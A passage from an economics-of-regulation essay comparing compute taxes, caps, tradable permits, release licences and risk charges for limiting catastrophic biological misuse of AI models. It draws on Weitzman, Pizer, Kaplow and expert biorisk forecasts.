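The worked example also assumes that the tax lowers frontier risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that whether it does depends on how safety and performance respond to spending. In the paper's model, developers race to build an advanced system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A compute tax raises the price of both performance and safety.

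Performance grows as a power of the compute a developer devotes to it, with exponent β. Safety grows as a power of safety compute, with exponent α, but falls as performance rises, by an amount that depends on a third number, θ. Combining these relationships gives:

safety = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor k, safety is multiplied by k^(α − θβ). Cutting both by the same proportion therefore increases safety only if θβ is larger than α. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition, θ > α/β, determines whether a higher compute price makes a race between identical developers safer.

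Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. (In the full model, the split between them can also change.) If θ is 2, so that powerful systems are much harder to make safe, the odds of 9 to 1 improve to about 12.7 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1, because the cut in safety work adds more risk than the weaker system removes. The coefficient of −4 in the worked example could therefore be positive.

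It is unclear which case is realistic. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that safety measures for language models also follow power laws, but they note that this evidence is much thinner than the evidence on performance. They also checked their claims by computer at many parameter values rather than proving them.

The results are stronger when the price of compute can differ between developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. When one developer is twice as productive as the other and safety is moderately hard to combine with performance, halving the compute price for the more productive one works best. When safety and performance conflict more severely, subsidising nobody works best. Subsidising a developer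 who thinks safety is difficult also helps, but only if the rival thinks it is far easier and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

So even among large developers, one price for everyone may be a poor instrument. The model doesn't cover low-compute developers because nobody can enter or leave the race in it, so it can't show whether a tax would push people towards small specialised models, the side effect in the worked example.

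### How well the counting holds up

The Tinbergen rule supports adding a second instrument to a compute tax, but that instrument could be another tax. If a tax on releasing virology models lowered low-compute risk by 5 points per unit, a tax of 7.8 would lower it by 39 points, as much as the licence of 4.875. The rule concerns only the number of instruments, so it cannot settle whether a price or a limit suits catastrophic harm better. Officials would have to decide which models count as virology models under either the tax or the licence.

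The assumption of fixed targets is also unrealistic, because no government has an agreed figure for acceptable pandemic risk. Acocella and colleagues describe how the economist Henri Theil, who developed Tinbergen's approach, replaced fixed targets with a loss that the government minimizes. A best policy then exists even when there are fewer instruments than targets. In the worked example, suppose the loss is the sum of the squared distances from the two targets. The best single tax is about 10.2, and low-compute risk is still 49. If the government gives low-compute risk ten times as much weight, the best tax rises to 12.4, but low-compute risk falls only to 48.8. Theil's method removes the contradiction between the targets but does not make the tax more effective against small models.

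A tax's effect on each risk will also change as developers respond to it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people anticipate policy and change their behaviour, so a government cannot assume that a policy's effects will stay constant. Acocella and colleagues reply that people can rarely cancel a policy completely, and that the rule of one instrument per target still holds if the analysis includes their reactions. Developers can respond to a compute tax by switching to a smaller model, fine-tuning an existing one or moving the work abroad, so a government with only one instrument is poorly placed to control both risks.

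Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that a government unsure how strongly its policies work should in general use all of its instruments, even if it has only one target. Using several policies reduces risk much as holding several investments does, because errors in different policies partly cancel out.

The licence in the worked example can show this. Suppose that each unit of strictness lowers low-compute risk by 8 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 4. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) gives the formula for a similar problem with interest rates. Applied here, it gives:

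s = (8 × 39) / (8² + 4²) = 3.9

This is less than the 4.875 that would be right if the effect were certain, because a stricter licence also makes the outcome less predictable. The typical miss (the square root of the average squared distance from the target) is 17.4 points. If the government adds controlled data access with the same average effect and uncertainty, and errors in the two policies are unrelated, the best setting for each is about 2.2 and the typical miss falls to 13 points. One of these policies would be redundant under the Tinbergen rule, but using both gives a better result when their effects are uncertain. The rule therefore gives a minimum number of instruments, and a government that knows little about dangerous biological models has reason to use more, as long as it can administer them all.

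The other half of Brainard's result, that uncertainty calls for weaker action, is harder to apply to catastrophes because the formula treats too little risk as just as bad as too much. Brainard noted exceptions, and later research has found more. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech given as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jefferson (2024) said that when policymakers cannot attach probabilities to what they fear, the appropriate response is often stronger than it would be under certainty. A regulator that followed Brainard's formula would make the licence most lenient when it knew least about how well licensing works, which is hard to defend if missing the target could mean a pandemic.

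## Theory: prices versus quantities when harm is rare and extreme

A government that adds a second instrument for low-compute models could tax the release of dangerous models or limit which models developers may release. The standard analysis of this choice is *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator does better by fixing a price or an amount.

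If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it would not matter whether it set a price or a quantity, because for every quantity there is normally a price that leads people to choose it. Setting the right price is also no easier, since it requires the same information about costs and benefits as setting the right quantity. Any difference between the two must therefore come from what the regulator does not know.

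### The formula, step by step

Weitzman treated what is regulated as a good, so he would count clean air rather than pollution. For dangerous models, let q be the amount of hazardous capability that developers keep out of circulation, measured on some agreed scale. Withholding it has a cost, C(q), including the research and medicine that the withheld models would have supported. The benefit, B(q), is the expected harm avoided. A tax on release acts as a price because a developer saves the tax on every unit withheld, while a limit fixes q directly.

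The regulator has to act before learning the costs, whereas developers find out their own costs and then decide. Let q̂ be the best fixed amount. Near q̂, Weitzman approximates the cost and benefit of withholding one more unit by straight lines:

marginal cost = C' + α + C''(q − q̂)

marginal benefit = B' + β + B''(q − q̂)

C' and B' are the regulator's best estimates at q̂, and α and β are its errors, which average zero. The variance of α, written σ², measures how unsure the regulator is about costs. C'' and B'' are the rates at which the cost and benefit of one more unit of withholding change as developers withhold more. C'' is positive because that cost rises, and B'' is negative because that benefit falls.

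The best fixed amount, q̂, sets expected marginal benefit equal to expected marginal cost (B' = C'). Developers then withhold q̂ however expensive or cheap this turns out to be.

The best fixed price is equal to the same expected marginal cost, C'. Developers who face it withhold capability until their true marginal cost reaches the price:

C' + α + C''(q − q̂) = C', so q − q̂ = −α/C''

When withholding costs more than the regulator expected, developers withhold less and pay tax on the rest. When it costs less, they withhold more. Compared with the fixed amount, this flexibility saves σ²/(2C'') on average. But it also makes q unpredictable, and because the benefit curve bends, shortfalls lose more than surpluses gain. The average effect on benefits is σ²B''/(2C''²), which is negative. Adding the two gives the advantage of prices over quantities:

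Δ = σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

Prices are better when Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. The regulator's error about benefits, β, does not appear in Δ because it causes the same expected loss under either instrument. So in this model, being unsure how much harm a catastrophe would do is not in itself a reason to prefer a limit.

Suppose C'' = 1 and σ² = 4. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is then typically off by 2, and so is the amount withheld under a price. The flexibility of a price saves 2 in expected costs. If B'' = −0.5, uncertainty about the amount withheld lowers expected benefits by 1, so Δ = +1 and a price is better. If B'' = −5, it lowers them by 10, so Δ = −8 and a quantity limit is better.

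### When a small shortfall is disastrous

Weitzman called benefits almost "kinked" when they change abruptly at a critical point. His examples include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. A regulator must avoid even small errors there. He thought many emergencies are like this, and that in them "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices".

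He gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering each airline to supply a few would be wasteful, because some airlines could do it much more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would get whatever number of planes turned up at the lowest cost, but too few might turn up, which would be disastrous.

Hazardous biology may be similar. Because a dangerous pathogen probably needs several traits at once, keeping the last missing capability out of circulation could avoid most of the harm. B'' in the formula would then be large and negative.

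Weitzman also noticed that prices can fail much more badly than quantities. As the benefit curve bends more sharply or the marginal cost line flattens, the loss from using a price instead of a quantity grows without limit. Prices have a comparably large advantage only under narrow conditions. They do even worse if the regulator doesn't know how strongly developers will respond to them. With B'' = −0.5, the price's advantage of +1 disappears once the standard deviation of that response is as large as its average. Uncertainty that large is plausible, because no government has ever taxed the release of virology models.

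The formula assumes that errors about costs and benefits are unrelated. For dual-use models, which can serve both medicine and misuse, they may rise together. A model that predicts unusually well which mutations let a virus escape immunity is worth more to vaccine designers, which makes withholding it more costly. It is also worth more to an attacker, which makes withholding it more beneficial. Weitzman gives a version of the formula for this case, in which s is the covariance of the two errors:

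Δ = σ²B''/(2C''²) + (σ² − 2s)/(2C'')

Suppose that in the example where prices had an advantage of 1, every extra dollar of marginal cost comes with an extra 50 cents of marginal benefit. Then s = 2, and Δ falls from +1 to −1. The tax performs badly because the developers with the most to gain from release pay it and release their models, which are also the most dangerous. If the most valuable models were the safest, s would be negative and the tax would look better than the basic formula suggests.

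### A climate model with catastrophes

The strongest evidence against relying on this reasoning comes from climate economics. Most studies favoured a carbon tax over emission limits because they assumed that damage grows gradually, and many people suspected that catastrophes would reverse the result. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested that suspicion with a modified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. The model had 13 uncertain quantities, such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. For each kind of damage, Pizer searched for the 50-year path of taxes and the 50-year path of tradable emission permits that each gave the highest expected welfare.

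He varied how sharply damage rises with warming. Up to the point where losses become very large, damage as a share of output is roughly:

damage = 1.3% × (warming / 3°C)^d

Six degrees of warming costs about 5% of output with d = 2, the usual assumption of gradual harm, and about 45% with d = 6. With d = 12, warming does almost no harm below three degrees and destroys the economy above four.

| Damage | Gain from the best tax | Gain from the best limit |
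|---|---|---|
| Gradual (d = 2) | $138 billion | $20 billion |
| Catastrophic (d = 12) | More than $34 trillion | Over $600 billion more than the tax |

The quantity limit did better than the tax in the catastrophic case, as Weitzman's formula implies, but by less than 2% of the gain. Across all the cases Pizer tried, the limit was never more than 10% better, and it was better only once d reached 6.

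One of the two reasons Pizer gives for the limit's small advantage is that a limit on emissions does not limit temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air or how much warming it will cause. To be safe if the climate is very sensitive, the government has to set a limit that is too strict in most other cases, which causes the same waste as a high tax.

A cap on training compute suffers much more from this weakness, because compute is a poor guide to biological hazard. A licence for releasing a particular model acts closer to the harm and so keeps more of a limit's theoretical advantage, although release is still only one step towards harm.

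Pizer's other reason is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that any sound policy brings a large benefit, and the difference between two sound policies looks small by comparison. A government choosing between a well-aimed tax on releases and a well-aimed licence should therefore care more about adopting one of them than about which one it adopts. This reasoning does not apply to a compute tax or a compute cap, because neither stops the small models and so neither brings that large benefit.

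His result also depends on the tax being able to prevent the catastrophe. In the simulations it always could, because they covered a finite number of scenarios and the tax could be set high enough to prevent catastrophe in the worst of them. Pizer acknowledges that this might not be possible in reality. A tax on model releases would fail in this way if even one developer, perhaps funded by a government, were willing to pay it however high it was.

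The best tax in the catastrophic case was also very high, rising from $35 per tonne of carbon in 2010 to more than $500 by 2060, because too little control was so much worse than too much. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government unsure of the harm could set a tax below its best estimate, which would limit the distortion and still raise revenue. That may be sensible for electricity prices near data centres, but for catastrophic harm, setting the tax too low is worse than setting it too high.

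### Not knowing where the threshold lies

Pizer's simulations assume everyone knows that the danger begins at three degrees. He argues separately that the case for limits weakens if nobody knows where the threshold is. When he let the threshold vary with a standard deviation of three degrees, the average damage across possible thresholds rose smoothly, much as in the gradual case, where taxes do better.

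Suppose a scale of hazardous capability has ten levels, and releasing a model at or above some critical level adds $1 billion of expected harm. If the critical level is known to be 7, the obvious policy is to allow levels 1 to 6 and forbid the rest. If the critical level is equally likely to be any of the ten, each extra level adds $100 million of expected harm. Marginal harm is then constant, so B'' is zero, and under Weitzman's formula a price of $100 million a level is the better instrument.

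This objection is serious for a compute cap. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so expected harm probably rises fairly smoothly with compute. There is therefore little reason to permit a run just under 10^26 FLOP and forbid one just over it.

Uncertainty about the threshold is a weaker objection to a licence, because a regulator who tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous task learns something about which side of the threshold it is on. Better tests leave less uncertainty to smooth out the jump in expected harm at the threshold, which strengthens the case for a limit. A licence based on poor tests would lose much of this advantage. The practical difference between a tax and a licence is also smaller than the theory suggests. A charge of $100 million would amount to a ban for almost any university group, so the choice of instrument would matter mainly for rich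 developers.

### How released models differ from emissions

Weitzman found that prices gain when many producers with independent costs supply the same thing. Their surprises partly cancel out, so the total is more predictable, and a price also leads the producers with the lowest costs to do the most. With n similar producers whose costs are unrelated, the formula becomes:

Δ = σ²B''/(2nC''²) + σ²/(2C'')

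In the example where quantities outperformed prices by 8, having ten producers instead of one cuts the loss from unpredictability from 10 to 1, which raises Δ from −8 to +1. Biological models come from hundreds of separate groups, which would seem to favour a tax.

But Weitzman adds up the producers' output, and harm from released models may not add up. If one group releases a model that gives an attacker what he needs, it helps little that the others hold back. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of finding release valuable enough to pay the tax. The chance that at least one of them releases a model is about 40%, and with 50 developers it is about 92%. Adding developers therefore makes the outcome worse, whereas in Weitzman's formula it makes the outcome safer. The same arithmetic applies to a licence if each developer might ignore it or get approval by mistake,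 so a licence is better only if it fails less often than the tax.

This also breaks the formula's assumption that each extra unit of a good brings less benefit than the one before, because withholding the final dangerous model may bring nearly all of the benefit. If so, the formula's numbers are unreliable, although Weitzman's point about small shortfalls still applies.

Releasing a model is a yes-or-no choice, while Weitzman's producers adjust by small amounts. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) studied a polluting industry that may respond to a tax by cutting its pollution completely or not at all. It found that allowing for these extremes gives the tax an extra advantage when marginal costs are very uncertain, and can reverse a recommendation to use quantities. This supports a release tax, because if the tax is high enough for every developer to withhold its model,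 moderate errors about costs no longer change the outcome. But at the other extreme the tax changes nothing, which is the outcome the regulator most wants to prevent when a model is dangerous.

Weitzman noted, however, that prices start at a disadvantage when something is hard to measure continuously but easy to check against a pass-fail test. Officials can hardly measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground around an open-pit mine, but they can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A government would need to quantify a model's hazardous capability to tax it, but would need only a pass-fail result to license the model.

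### Harm that cannot be undone

Weitzman's comparison matters only because regulators cannot adjust instantly. If they could correct a price or a quantity as soon as they saw a mistake, neither would have an advantage. A regulator who sets the wrong emissions tax can at least correct the rate for the next year, but cannot recall a released model with a later tax or limit.

The well-known paper *Prices vs. Quantities: The Irrelevance of Irreversibility* (Baldursson and von der Fehr, 2004) seems to show that irreversibility is unimportant when choosing between a tax and tradable quotas. It compares the two when some firms can cut pollution only by buying equipment that they can never resell. In its simplest model, with an interest rate of 5%, the tax is better as long as marginal damage is less than about 1.02 times as steep as marginal cost. Without the irreversible investment, the threshold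 is exactly 1.

But their result is about irreversible spending by firms, and we can learn little from it about irreversible harm. Damage in their model depends only on current emissions, so it stops when the emissions stop. They also prove that a quota is the best policy in a case closer to a catastrophe, where damage is low enough below a known level of emissions but grows without bound above it.

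A simple example shows why irreversible harm matters. Suppose releasing a model would bring $20 million of benefits, all of them to its developer. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release would do $150 million of harm. A corrective tax would equal the expected harm, $15 million. The developer would pay it and release the model, and society would gain $5 million on average.

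Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the test and the delay would together cost $2 million. Releasing the model only if it passes is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2, or $16 million. Waiting is better because release is irreversible, and a developer that waits can still release the model next year.

A licence can require a test before release. A tax could have the same effect if the government charged nothing for a model that passed and $150 million for one that failed, since the developer would then wait for the result. A simple flat tax of $15 million, charged regardless of the result, gives the developer no reason to wait. Irreversibility is therefore more an argument for testing before release than an argument against prices.

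### A tax that rises with quantity

Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, thinks Weitzman's comparison is unfair to taxes because it allows the government only a single flat tax rate, fixed for all time, even though marginal harm rises with the quantity of pollution. Kaplow would set the rate at each quantity equal to the expected marginal harm at that quantity. Weitzman conceded that there was no reason in principle to consider only flat prices and fixed quantities, and said he chose them because they are simple and familiar.

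In the earlier notation, developers facing Kaplow's tax withhold capability until their true marginal cost equals the expected marginal benefit. The amount withheld then differs from q̂ by −α/(C'' − B''), and the gain over the best fixed amount is σ²/(2(C'' − B'')), which is always positive. With C'' = 1 and σ² = 4, the results are:

| Instrument | Gain over the best fixed amount, B'' = −0.5 | Gain over the best fixed amount, B'' = −5 |
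|---|---|---|
| Best flat price | +1 | −8 |
| Tax equal to expected marginal harm | +1.33 | +0.33 |

Kaplow is right that the rising tax beats both of Weitzman's instruments, but in the steep case it does so by behaving almost like a limit. When the regulator's cost estimate is off by 2, the amount withheld changes by only 0.33, compared with 2 under the flat price. Kaplow says the tax would jump to infinity at a known tipping point, which is a ban. Like Pizer, he expects uncertainty about the tipping point to smooth the tax schedule.

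Such a tax would be easy to run for greenhouse gases because the amount in the atmosphere changes slowly. The government would publish the schedule in advance and use that amount to set the rate each year. But the release of one AI model could increase the dangerous capability in circulation from none to a great deal in a day, and raising the rate the following year would be too late. A tax that rose with each model's own capability could act in time, but officials would have to measure that capability before release, as they would for a licence.

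Kaplow also explains that the best tax no longer equals expected marginal harm when costs and harms are correlated. He thinks this hardly matters for the climate, where the cost of alternative energy has little to do with the effects of warming. It probably matters a lot for dual-use biology, where the same ability creates both the value and the danger.

He does identify a real weakness of limits. With a tax or a market in permits, the government can learn what its policy costs firms by seeing how much they will pay. A regulator that simply sets an amount doesn't learn this. An agency that refused licences for virology models might never find out how much medical research it had prevented.

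### Judging policies by the worst case

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, lets the regulator use any tax schedule, including the kinds Kaplow favors, and still finds that a limit is often best. The regulator knows how much people value an activity and the average harm it does, but not which people do the harm, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. For harmful activities, that policy is a ceiling on the amount, with no tax below it. When people can only do the activity or not do it, the best policy is a ban, or no intervention if people would lose too much from a ban.

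An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 developers each want to release a model, and the average harm per model is $3 million, or $300 million in total. A tax persuades 90 of them not to release. In the worst case, the remaining ten models cause all $300 million of harm, so the tax sacrifices the benefits of 90 models without guaranteeing any reduction in harm. A ban would prevent all $300 million of harm, and it is worthwhile if the 100 releases together are worth less than that.

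Kang reaches the opposite conclusion, that a flat tax equal to the average harm is the best policy, when the regulator knows that the people keenest on an activity tend to do less harm with it. The case for a flat tax therefore depends heavily on whether the developers most eager to release biological models are more dangerous or safer than the rest. The Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse capabilities and its accessibility, which gives a regulator little reason to assume that eager developers are safer.

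Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, applies a worst-case rule to carbon policy. Weitzman's formula needs a probability distribution for costs, and Hill doubts that climate science can supply one. Hill instead considers every distribution consistent with the evidence and judges a policy by its highest expected total cost across them, including both the cost of cutting emissions and the remaining damage.

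If the evidence sets only upper and lower bounds on costs, on marginal costs and on their slope, Hill proves that the best permit scheme is never worse than the best tax. It is strictly better if, in addition, a tax would leave the size of the emissions cut uncertain and marginal damage is steep enough:

slope of marginal damage > C_low × C_worst / (C_worst − C_low)

C_low is the lowest slope of marginal cost that the evidence allows, and C_worst is the slope when costs are at their worst. Suppose C_worst is 1 and C_low is 0.2. Under Hill's formula, permits are better when the slope of marginal damage is above 0.25, whereas Weitzman's requires a slope above 1. With a slope of 0.5, as in the first example, Weitzman's formula favours prices and Hill's favours quantities. If we know only that the slope of marginal cost is positive, Hill's formula always favours permits.

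Hill wrote to 14 of the 16 lead authors who worked on the relevant chapter of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Five replied, and the lead author for the section on these costs did not believe there were established results about the slope. Regulators of biological models know even less, since no one has estimated how the cost of withholding capability rises as developers withhold more.

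But Hill prefers permits because a tax could make firms cut emissions too much, whereas the usual fear is that a tax will let a disaster through. In the worst case for his tax, cutting emissions is expensive at first and then becomes unexpectedly cheap, so firms cut far more than the avoided damage is worth. Applied to models, the worry would be that a tax leads developers to withhold too much useful research, which is a good reason to prefer a limit but an odd one to give when the goal is to prevent a pandemic.

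A more general version of the theorem covers cases where the evidence supports some probabilities but not a single distribution. It splits the comparison between taxes and permits into a part for ordinary risk, which resembles Weitzman's formula, and a part for severe uncertainty, which reflects how far apart the plausible distributions are. Taxes tend to do better when the first part is larger, and permits when the second is. It would be wasteful for a regulator who has reasonable probabilities to ignore them and use a deliberately pessimistic rule like Hill's or Kang's.

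### Caps and permits for compute

Two proposals from 2026 apply this theory to AI by controlling compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, proposes a hard annual cap on the compute each company uses for research and development. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax whose rate rises as they approach it. A separate cap on single training runs would stop companies from putting their whole allowance into one model.

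Following Weitzman, the proposal uses caps for harms that may arrive suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and a tax for harms that grow smoothly and to which society can adapt. A company could also earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. According to the proposal, a tax slows companies less over time, because more capable AI makes them willing to pay more. The market will also allocate compute badly if those willing to pay the most also create the most risk, which is the dual-use correlation described earlier.

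The combination of a tax and caps is sensible for large general models, but it does nothing for a low-compute biological model, because the tax deliberately exempts small developers and the caps are far above the compute they use. The proposal's example limit of 10^27 FLOP is 100,000 times the compute used in a specialised training run of 10^22 FLOP. The proposal also rejects a simple market in compute permits, on the grounds that a FLOP used by a start-up does not do the same harm as one used in a leading laboratory.

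In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph tries to solve this problem with risk weights. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them. Developers would trade permits to use that compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, so that a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", and that developers might split up their work to stay below the thresholds.

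In principle, the regulator could set the weights high enough to cover small models. A run of 10^22 FLOP would need a weight of 10,000 to require as many permits as an unweighted run of 10^26. If permits doubled the cost of compute for an unweighted run, the small run's developer would owe about $170 million for permits instead of $17,000. But the regulator would first have to recognise the small run as high-stakes, and evaluators would have to judge how dangerous the model was. Once they had, the regulator could simply refuse permission. Trading would also let any developer with enough money buy the permits, so a cap on total weighted compute would not prevent a single catastrophic release.

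Weitzman allowed for a different kind of mixture, in which a regulator can set a price for one activity and a quantity for another when the uncertainties about their costs are unrelated. His example is a quota for fish from a large lake and a price for fish from a small pond. The earlier combination of a compute tax for large general models and a licence for dangerous specialised ones is another example.

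## Setting a rate when probabilities are unknown and beliefs differ

The right tax on releasing a dangerous model depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Under Pigou's rule, the tax on one release equals the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The table applies this rule to a loss of $10 trillion, the equivalent of a million deaths valued at $10 million each. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

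| Added probability of a catastrophe | Corrective tax on one release |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |

A regulator who cannot choose between these probabilities might treat them as equally likely to be right. The average is then about 1 in 3,000, and the tax is about $3.4 billion. Replacing the lowest probability with zero would reduce the tax by only about $330,000, but halving the highest would reduce it by about $1.7 billion. The rate therefore depends mostly on how much weight the regulator gives the most pessimistic estimate.

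But many errors in the rate make no practical difference. If releasing a model is worth $20 million to its developer, the developer will withhold it whether the tax is $100 million or $10 billion. The regulator only needs to know whether the added probability is above or below 1 in 500,000, where the expected loss equals $20 million.

The probability also has to cover every year in which people can use the model. A model that adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe each year for ten years adds about 1 in 100,000 in total, and the yearly figure may rise as other tools improve. The probability a release adds also depends on what is public. If an attacker can already download a similar model, one more release adds little risk, so the corrective tax on it should be low even if the model is very dangerous.

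### What forecasters think

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

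The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The same institute later surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If such an outbreak caused a loss of $10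 trillion, the expected loss would be $30 billion a year at the median and between $500 million and $100 billion across that range.

These surveys are decent evidence that informed people consider the risk small but far from negligible, and that they expect it to depend on AI capabilities and safeguards. They are much less useful for setting a tax on one model. The forecasts cover every human cause of an outbreak anywhere in the world, and the questions about AI concern language models, not specialised biological ones. Neither survey included a question about how much of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a single release would account for. At the same assumed loss, the whole rise would add $120 billion a year to expected losses. A release that accounted for a thousandth of it would add $120 million a year, and one that accounted for a millionth would add $120,000.

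Nobody can check the forecasts against experience either, since an event with a yearly probability of 0.3% happens about once in 330 years. The closest check is the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier, whose results the second group tried to predict. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the three main tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%. This group overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, although participants in the other survey had underestimated how soon it would do well on a virology test.

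Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after telling them the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, which may partly reflect conformity, because the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results.

The rate might also depend on whom the government asked. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally thought a biological catastrophe was less likely than specialists did.

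A more promising way to set a tax rate starts from what a model can do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of capability tests into estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. A regulator could in principle use this method for a specialised model, though the rate would still depend largely on judgement.

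### Charging pathogen research for its risk

The strongest case for putting a price on this kind of hazard comes from an older dispute about laboratory research. In 2012, scientists reported making H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in humans, able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. The US government paused its funding for such experiments and commissioned a study from the firm Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words.

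Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, argue that regulators don't need to quantify the benefits of research. Analysts can break an accidental pandemic into steps and estimate each from accident records and models of how disease spreads. Nobody can list in advance what an experiment might discover, but grant reviewers already compare projects with uncertain benefits. They propose estimating only the risk, converting it into money and adding it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then judge, as usual, whether the science is worth the full cost.

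Insurers could set the price if the law required laboratories to buy insurance. Or a body commissioned by the state could estimate the risk, convert deaths into money using standard values for a statistical life, and charge the laboratory. The state's charge works better for deliberate misuse, because no court has to trace an attack back to a particular research group.

Farquhar and colleagues do not calculate a price for any experiment, so the numbers here are invented to show how the method would work. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The charge is $1 million, which doubles the project's cost. If another team could answer the same question with a harmless strain for $1.3 million, the charge gives reviewers who would have chosen the cheaper project a reason to choose the safer one. It also gives scientists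 a reason to look for safer methods before they apply.

Without such a charge, other people bear the cost. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright in Britain, caused by poorly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that a particular party had been negligent, so they could not seek damages, and governments, farmers and consumers paid. Checks at publication were also weak. In a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none reported ever rejecting a paper on biosecurity grounds.

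There are several objections to the charge, which Farquhar and colleagues try to answer:

- It would leave less money for research. They suggest that governments increase research budgets to compensate, since the public already pays for disasters.
- Laboratories might hide accidents to keep their charges low. The assessors could ignore recent accidents when setting the price.
- Assessing every project would be slow. The charge could apply only to the most dangerous work, with one price for each category.
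- Research might move to countries without a charge. They expect many scientists to stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that journals require proof of insurance.

The last answer is less convincing for AI models, because a developer can rent chips in another country without leaving a leading laboratory. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier working paper by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), warned of another difficulty, that official risk estimates could become politicised because no profit motive would keep them accurate. It also left open whether one country should keep the money when the risk is global.

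The proposal suits biological models in one respect, because universities produce most of the publicly documented ones and research funders could add the charge to grants. A reviewer who saw a $100 million risk charge beside $17,000 of computing would probably reject the project or ask for a safer design. A laboratory could not simply pay the charge and proceed, as it could with an ordinary tax, because a reviewer has to approve the spending.

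The charge would be harder to estimate for AI, though, because accident records are little help in predicting how people might misuse a published model. Farquhar and colleagues accept that malicious use is harder to estimate than accidents, but think it is still easier than the benefits of research. Gryphon Scientific eventually quantified some security risks, but not the risk that someone would misuse the information the experiments produced, which is the closest parallel to the risk from publishing a model.

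### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

Even if the regulator settles on a probability, developers may disagree with it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study the case where developers sincerely believe their algorithms are safer than the rest of society believes, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. They conclude that taxes generally do not achieve the best outcome, but staged approval does.

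Suppose a release is worth $20 million, all of which goes to the developer, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The regulator thinks the release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while the developer thinks it adds a 1 in 10 million chance. Under a tax on realised harm, which the developer pays only after a disaster, the developer expects to pay $1 million, so it releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the release causes $100 million in expected harm, for a net loss to society of $80 million. The developer would release the model even if it could pay the full $10 trillion. If it could pay and also shared the regulator's beliefs, the tax would lead it to release only models whose benefits exceeded their expected harm.

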